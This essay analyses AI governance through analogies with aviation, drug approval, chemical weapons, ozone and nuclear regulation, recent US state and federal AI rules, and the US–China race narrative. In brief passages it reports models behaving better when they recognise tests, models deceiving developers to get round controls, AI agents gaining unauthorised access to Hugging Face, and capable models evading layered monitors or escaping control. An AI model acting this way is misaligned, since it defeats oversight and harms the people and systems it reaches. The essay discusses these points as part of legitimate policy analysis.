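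Resilience could weaken the case for a strike in two ways. An attack is less likely to work if the project can survive it, and a country that can survive its rival's success has less to lose by waiting. Delaney points out that even an early superintelligence would find it hard to disable every nuclear weapon, because states can disconnect their command systems from outside networks. Suppose such measures cut the loss from 100 to 40. A strike that works half the time and brings the attacker a loss of 20 would then not be worthwhile, even if the government were certain of the disaster.

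That would be a real gain if governments mainly fear each other. It would do much less to protect against an AI system that escapes its developers' control, since a country with secure missiles could still lose its economy or its population to such a system. Resilience could even make an escape more likely, because a government that no longer fears sabotage can let its developers go faster.

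## Are aviation, medicines or chemical weapons better models?

Treaties, inspectorates and threats of sabotage all treat AI as a problem between states. But governments control most dangerous technology by regulating the companies that make it, and some leading figures in AI now want the same for AI. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that frontier models should be tested and audited "like airplanes", and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails (Turan, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, 2026). In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called for an approval system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

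Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, but the rules for aircraft and drugs differ in what a company has to prove and when. As with the nuclear comparison, anyone making these comparisons has to identify the feature that produced the outcome and then find it in AI.

| System | What governments control | Who must prove safety | Who checks | What industry gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
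| Civil aviation | Aircraft designs, factories, airlines and pilots | The manufacturer, for each design | National regulators, and separate investigators after accidents | Access to foreign markets, at the price of slow and costly certification |
| Medicines | The sale of each new drug | The company, through trials on people | A national regulator, before sale | Public trust and protection from untested rivals, at the price of years of trials |
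| Chemical weapons | The weapons and their main ingredients | Nobody, but states must declare relevant plants | International inspectors, including in private plants | Continued free trade in chemicals, in return for inspections |
| Biological weapons | Germs and toxins held for hostile use | Nobody | No international inspectors | Drug companies kept their secrets |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Production and trade | Nobody, because the treaty phased the chemicals out | Governments report figures, and scientists measure the air | Producers lost a cheap product and sold dearer substitutes |
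| Civil nuclear power | The building and running of each reactor | The operator, before it gets a licence | A national regulator with inspectors at each plant | A cap on liability, but expensive delays |

### Aircraft certificates and crash investigators

In 1944, governments meeting in Chicago agreed to set common standards for civil aviation, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has maintained them since 1947. ICAO leaves certification to national regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. A manufacturer has to show by calculation, ground tests and test flights that its design meets detailed rules. The regulator then issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft of that design. Other countries normally accept the certificate or confirm it after a shorter review. Countries also have a reason to keep up their own standards,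 because if the FAA judges that a country's regulator falls short of ICAO's rules, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States.

After a crash, separate investigators look for the cause. ICAO's rules make preventing accidents the investigators' sole purpose and leave blame to the courts. Two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air in 1954. British engineers put another Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights until the metal cracked. Manufacturers everywhere learned from the result. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimate that a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

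Aviation's safety record depends on aircraft that stay the same after certification and fly within known limits of speed, altitude and weight. It also depends on accidents being impossible to hide and on the industry surviving them.

Certification only partly suits AI models. Copies of a model's weights are identical, unlike any two aircraft. But the developer may retrain the model a month later, or connect it to new tools that let it do things nobody tested, and users can ask it for almost anything. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania says that even the developers seem unable to predict or control their systems reliably. Certification works much better when the AI does one job inside a product. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and it lets a manufacturer agree in advance which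 later changes will need no new review.

AI accidents are also harder to notice than plane crashes. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) makes the same point by contrasting a nuclear meltdown, which is hard to miss, with AI misuse, which criminals could carry out from any ordinary office. Some AI failures have become public, but usually because the victim or the developer chose to report them.

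### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people belonged to the unit that did this, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The practice had a good record until the 737 MAX.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In Boeing's original safety analysis, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, engineers raised this to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian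 Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

Boeing had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

Delegation has an advantage, because the people who build an aircraft know it best. It failed here because those people depended on Boeing for their pay, and because the FAA no longer understood the design well enough to notice what Boeing had left out. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in choosing these employees and banned managers from interfering with their work.

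An AI regulator would start at least as dependent on the companies it regulates as the FAA had become. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies building them. The FAA, by contrast, had engineers who had spent their careers on earlier aircraft.

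The MAX also shows how quickly regulators can act after a mistake. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and most of the world, including the United States, followed within two more days. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers almost as fast, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Approval before sale

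American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe, which led Congress in 1962 to also require proof that drugs work. Companies now test a drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and then often thousands, to limit the harm if it turns out to be dangerous.

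Hatheway cites drug trials as an example of an industry that does not judge its own risks. This is only partly right, because drug companies pay for and run their own trials. The independent judgment comes from the FDA, which sets the standard of evidence, usually comments on the plan beforehand, examines the detailed data and can inspect the clinics. An AI regulator could therefore let developers do much of the testing, provided it had the staff and powers to check their results.

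Even a good drug trial can miss serious harms. If *n* people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3 ÷ *n*, so a trial of 3,000 people can only rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000. A drug that kills one patient in 2,000 has about a 22 per cent chance of causing no deaths in that trial, but would kill about 5,000 people if ten million took it. Regulators therefore also collect reports of side effects after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

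AI developers can run many more tests than drug companies, because the tests don't need patients. A million tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. But if people use the model a billion times a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. A pill acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, found in 2025 that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better because of it.

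Drug approval works because the product does not change, doctors can measure its effects, and most of the risk falls on the patient who hopes to benefit. This lets a regulator weigh the benefits against the risks for a particular disease. An AI model may benefit one person and harm someone unconnected to them, and nobody has agreed how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable in exchange for better software.

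The United States came close to an approval system in 2026 without settling that question. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author used to work on AI policy in the White House, argues that the scheme was voluntary only in name. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The essay says nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. A regulator under Hinton's proposal would likewise need a standard before it could run an approval system, because without one officials find it safest to refuse everything.

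Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body would at least separate the two steps. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the body's 30-day review for cyber, biological and deception risks would be voluntary at first, and passing would become compulsory only once the tests had proved reliable. Thirty days is very short compared with medicine, where the FDA aims to review an ordinary application in ten months, after the company has spent years on trials.

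### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best example of international inspectors working inside private companies. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison. It also lists the most important chemicals for inspection and sorts them by how much peaceful use they have. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both inks and mustard gas. States declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year.

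The companies accepted this partly because they had helped to design it. The American manufacturers' association advised the negotiators, tried out inspections at its members' plants and lobbied the Senate to ratify. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Inspectors can also protect trade secrets, such as a company's recipes, by setting their instruments to identify only the chemicals they are looking for. An inspector at an AI laboratory might similarly run a test that shows only whether a model crosses a danger threshold, which would expose much less than reading the laboratory's messages and code.

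Some members have still evaded the convention's controls. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, declared a stockpile and went on using chemical weapons. Members can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. The convention's clearest success is the destruction, by July 2023, of all the stockpiles that governments were willing to declare.

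The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then expanded a secret germ-weapons programme. When governments negotiated a verification agreement in the 1990s, American drug companies feared for their trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that it would endanger those secrets and still not catch cheats.

That argument was partly self-interested, but the technologies do differ. A useful arsenal of nerve gas takes tonnes of recognisable ingredients and special equipment, whereas germs can be grown from a single vial in the same tanks used to make vaccines. A cheat can also quickly destroy the evidence of germ production.

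Training a frontier model is like running a large chemical plant, because both require many purchases and a large building. The finished weights are more like a germ culture, because anyone with one small copy can make as many more as they want. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) similarly argues that AI risk is more dispersed than nuclear risk, because a few states keep nuclear arsenals in known places while AI models spread through ordinary commerce. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Inspections like those for chemical weapons could therefore cover the training of new models, but published models would need something closer to public health, with early warning and defences against misuse.

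### Ozone and the price of a substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. They later agreed to phase them out completely, gave poorer countries more time and set up a fund to pay for those countries' switch to alternatives. Countries have since cut their use of the controlled chemicals by about 99 per cent.

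Members also had to stop importing CFCs, and some products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. Without that rule, factories could have moved to those countries and kept selling to the same customers. Countries that stayed out also lost export markets for these goods, and their losses grew as more countries joined.

DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making the chemicals. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and substitutes would cost buyers several times as much, so nobody would switch unless governments restricted CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a chance to profit. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history of the negotiations, is more sceptical, because no company had full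 replacements ready in 1986. All three writers agree that the limits came first and pushed companies to develop substitutes faster.

An AI treaty could copy the trade rule more easily than the substitute. Companies want access to rich markets, and NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois together are about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A rule in those states reaches far beyond them. But customs officers can't stop a download the way they can stop a refrigerator. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

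Specialised AI systems could replace a general one in some jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. But developers most want to sell a single system that can do whatever an office worker can do, and nobody offers an equally useful alternative that is known to be safer. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and still sell other refrigerants, whereas a company that gave up frontier models would lose most of what its investors are paying for.

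### Reactors and the bill for an accident

In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. A company that wants to build one has to submit a detailed safety analysis and convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the public will be adequately protected. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company does not get a licence. The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every plant, and they walk around it every working day. One proposal in Hatz's review would put the same burden of proof on AI developers.

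*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows the graded scale as well. American officials sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories and laboratories into biosafety levels, each with its own safeguards. The framework would have federal agencies publish similar levels for AI within six months and place independent examiners inside the companies. The examiners could start soon, but the scale is harder to develop. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which can be measured. Six months is optimistic for developing an AI scale that experts would accept.

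Insurers would not cover a major nuclear accident in full, and manufacturers would not build reactors without cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator bought $60 million of private insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody owed anything above that. Today each operator buys $500 million of cover, and after a serious accident every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Victims of a major accident do not have to prove negligence, and they know where to claim because the operator's cover extends to its suppliers. But Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 23 trillion yen, roughly $160 billion, which is ten times the American fund. Freeing the industry from costs above the cap subsidizes it and weakens operators' reason to prevent the worst accidents.

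The shared contribution has a better effect, because it gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators also set up an institute that inspects their plants and grades them privately. Joseph Rees, who studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that they took the grades seriously because they believed one more accident anywhere could end the industry, and because the NRC backed the institute.

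AI companies could afford a similar fund. If the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 split $16 billion equally, each would owe about $2.7 billion. They might also fear that one company's disaster would bring harsh rules for everyone. But AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain business from a rival's ordinary failure, whereas electric utilities mostly had separate territories and lost nothing by helping one another.

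### What the new rules borrow

Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law. Once the Act's postponed rules take effect, makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to get them assessed against set requirements before selling them and again after a substantial change. In many cases the makers will do the assessment themselves. Like certification, this approach suits systems with one purpose. The Act sets separate duties for the largest general-purpose models, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, because no one can assess a product for every use its buyers might find.

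Illinois borrowed from finance in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

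The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every audit. Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 with securities law, which requires companies to tell investors the truth but does not stop them from selling a bad investment. Fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold.

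According to Shaw Local, a coalition of start-ups complained about the cost of the audits, which is a weak objection to a duty that begins at $500 million in revenue. TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, had a better argument. It said that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, but even capable auditors need standards to apply. The problem is smaller when a developer's framework is precise, because checking whether the developer kept a specific promise is fairly objective.

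Two reports agree that only Illinois requires audits every year, but they disagree about whether New York requires any. NPR Illinois says that New York requires one when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither New York nor California requires any.

The White House accord of 29 September resembles the way companies guard against false financial reporting. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to see that problems get fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally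 binding".

Accounting once relied on auditors with little outside supervision. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from advising the company than from auditing it. In 2002, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created a public board to inspect auditing firms. The accord has independent directors but no such board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. The 737 MAX exposed the same weakness, although the FAA at least had the legal power to refuse a certificate.

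After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Congress could still change the Illinois rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a revision outlined on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but no speaker at the debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) expected a comprehensive law within a year. Utah is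 considering mandatory audits, and its legislators are asking how to avoid conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

### Harm that nobody can repair

Aviation became safe because investigators studied crashes, regulators can withdraw a drug, and nuclear insurance pays people after they have lost their homes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for threats to humanity's survival, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped someone start a pandemic that killed billions, investigators and compensation funds would come too late.

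This is a strong objection to relying on liability or on lessons from accidents. It is weaker against licensing, because the FDA and the NRC require evidence before anyone sells a drug or starts a reactor. Engineers also estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 100 years, its backup generators fail one time in 100, and the building that should contain the radiation fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, a major release would happen about once in a million years.

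The failures may not be independent. If the same disaster cuts the power and floods the generators, as happened at Fukushima, the estimate becomes once in 10,000 years. It is easy to make the same mistake of assuming independence with AI. A developer might rely on training, a second model that monitors the first, and limits on what the system can reach, but a model capable enough to get round one of these safeguards may get round the others too. Reactor engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times to learn how often they fail. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for a system more capable than any they have built, so a regulator who demanded proof at the nuclear standard might have to refuse a licence. Anyone who thinks the danger is great enough to justify that standard should accept this result, but it would amount to a ban and, like any ban, would require rival states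 to agree.

Industries can learn from near misses without waiting for a catastrophe. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and ICAO's rules call for investigating serious incidents even when nobody died. A similar system for AI could already study incidents such as the one in July 2026, when a large number of AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

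The Illinois law might not have required a report of that break-in. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers will also have to send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But these summaries will cover only dangers the developer has recognised and assessed, whereas an aviation investigator can start from an event that the airline did not understand.

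## Are governments racing each other, or do companies sell the idea of a race?

When American legislators propose audits, licences or a slower pace for AI, companies and officials often reply that such rules would hold back American developers while Chinese developers carried on. If governments take risks because they fear falling behind, the rivalry explanation is right, and domestic rules can do little without an international agreement. But this argument also suits companies that would rather avoid the rules, and some researchers think companies created much of the fear.

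### Why a government might race

A government can join a race that it would prefer nobody ran. Suppose that, for each of two countries, mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a government can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. The United States should therefore hold back if it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China will do the same, but race if it thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Anyone who persuades American officials to lower their estimate from 80 to 50 per cent changes American policy, even if nothing has changed in China.

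Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a government would do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington assumes a prisoner's dilemma when the commercial side of AI, at least, is closer to a stag hunt. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, on its own, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI in factories and hospitals. The comparison fails there because an American company might build superintelligence without Chinese help, and that possibility makes racing tempting.

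American officials talk as if they are in a race. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the country was racing for global dominance in AI, and promised to remove rules that slowed developers down. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, went further when he ordered AI into a range of military systems. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far an AI system pursues what people intend. Hegseth accepts a safety risk and gives rivalry as the reason, and his department earns no profit from doing so.

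President Biden's advisers spoke in similar terms when they were not named. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with them came back to China, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the reporters' remark that the officials were "unusually blunt in private". This partly meets Khong's standard for sincerity, that officials reason in private as they do in public. It is weaker evidence than the declassified papers he used, because an official who briefs a journalist is still trying to influence a story.

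Export controls are harder to dismiss as talk. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, even though American suppliers lost sales. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a snowball effect, which is the pattern expected in a security dilemma.

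China's five-year plan of March 2026 also gives American planners reason to worry. It commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which otherwise disputes the idea of a race. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan had called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, so an American official could reasonably conclude that China is removing the main obstacle to catching up.

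Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the best-known case for staying ahead. He warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies scale up quickly, deny their rivals advanced chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that staying ahead also helps with safety, because only a country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to make its systems safe.

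In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that Aschenbrenner assumes a government that wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that in an administration that has announced a pursuit of dominance and shown little interest in alignment. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead helps safety only if the government is willing to let it shrink, and a government that treats every narrowing of the gap as a defeat will never do that.

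### How far behind is China?

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates the gap by comparing two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The testers first set 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the two Chinese models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared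 with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested through most of 2025.

The institute warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from this result, and says it does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The institute compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, so the result provides no information about models that companies in either country have kept to themselves.

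Other estimates range from a couple of months to a couple of years. Graylin says the gap between the best models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, but does not explain how anyone measured it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the US lead at one to two years, based on the United States having about ten times as much compute. These figures can all be roughly right because they concern different things. A country may publish models nearly as good as its rival's and still have far fewer chips for running them or training the next ones.

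### A race without a finish line

Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, think "race" is the wrong word. The Action Plan compares AI with the space race, which ended when Americans planted a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no similar endpoint, because each side would keep adding capabilities. The leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering the other side, crippling its research or threatening to destroy it. They write that if officials intend to do any of this, they should tell the public.

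Even the space race had a finish line only because President Kennedy chose one. In 1961, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first person in orbit, he chose a Moon landing, a goal distant enough for the United States to reach it first. A government could also declare a finish line for AI, perhaps the first system that does all of a researcher's work. That would be a political choice too, and the competition would continue afterwards.

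Arbel and Tokson's second argument is that a lead in AI is hard to keep because competitors learn from the leader's advances. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning at length first. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson accept these counterexamples, but attribute them to factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, which nobody can copy from a paper.

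The argument is convincing at today's pace, but a lag of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose ability, measured on some scale, doubles every four months. A rival six months behind has about 35 per cent of the leader's ability, and that proportion stays the same as both improve. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would leave the rival with less than 2 per cent. Leaks would then have to close the gap within weeks to make much difference.

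Arbel and Tokson recognize this exception. They doubt that self-improvement will be that fast, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and chips and electricity will run short. They overstate China's advantage in electricity, though. In 2024 China added about a third as much generating capacity as the whole American grid contains, not more than the whole grid, as they claim.

Their case shows more convincingly that a race would be unwise than that nobody is racing. The nuclear arms race also had no finish line, and Soviet spies obtained secrets from the United States, which was ahead, but it was still a race. The rivalry explanation requires only that governments fear falling behind, whether or not they have good reason to.

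### How companies used the China argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, believes the fear comes largely from the United States. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used it, and one of those co-authors retells much of that work in the Transformer article. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research groups that influenced Biden's chip policy. The publication is therefore not neutral, but the article's examples are specific enough to assess.

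American alarm began in 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most mental work as well as people can. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

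In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned that limits on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. A photographer captured his notes, which the AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, quotes. If a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to call American technology companies a "key asset for America" and make an argument about China.

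In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, reports that opponents also relied heavily on economic arguments, and that appeals to national security work better in Washington. The fight over SB 1047 therefore shows that the industry used the China argument, but it is weak evidence that the argument led to the veto.

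OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan in March 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every policy the company wanted, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Google and Anthropic also appealed to competition with China in their submissions. The companies agree about the race but disagree about how to win it, and each company's plan includes something that it sells or needs. Anthropic wants strict chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by selling chips. Scale AI's chief executive took out a full-page advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war", and the company had a $249 million contract with the Pentagon.

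Executives have relied on opposite accounts of China's rules to caution against regulation. Zuckerberg warned that China would gain because its rules were looser. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) records that, in the congressional hearings of 2023 and 2024, the head of the company DeepMedia AI cautioned senators against copying China's existing regulations. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and notes that its government reviews models before their public release. Much of that review concerns political content, so a Chinese developer may face strict censorship and still have few duties to guard against a catastrophe. But the existence of these rules undermines the claim that any regulation at all would give China the lead.

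### Chip sales

A government that sincerely feared losing an AI race would at least refuse to sell its rival the means to win, but the record on chip sales is mixed.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the popularity of using chips as a chokepoint to researchers worried about superintelligence, and some of the officials who drew up the 2022 controls came from research centres with similar concerns. The idea did not come from generals or the chip industry. The controls went against the interests of one of America's most valuable companies, which counts against the profit explanation, at least in the simple version where industry always gets its way.

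In July 2025, the same month it released the Action Plan, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip with reduced performance, to China. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing. Nvidia had lobbied hard for permission to sell, and some of the officials who supported it, including David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, also cited the race as a reason not to regulate safety.

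Astral Codex Ten tries to show how inconsistent those positions are. It puts the cost of the American safety bills then under discussion at 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of training a model, and estimates that generous chip exports could cut the American compute advantage from about tenfold to twofold. If a tenfold advantage gives an 18-month lead and each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 2 per cent loss shortens the lead by about five days, while a cut to twofold shortens it by more than a year. The estimate for the bills is rough, and a rule that halted training would shorten the lead much more. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the chip sales would still have a far larger effect than the bills.

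Sacks has a consistent answer. He defines victory as a world that runs on American technology, and other officials around him dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Someone who expects decades of ordinary commercial competition can see selling chips to China as a way to keep customers and slow the growth of a Chinese supplier. But this position removes the reason for taking risks with safety, because a country cannot lose permanent dominance by taking a few weeks to test its models if no one is about to win it.

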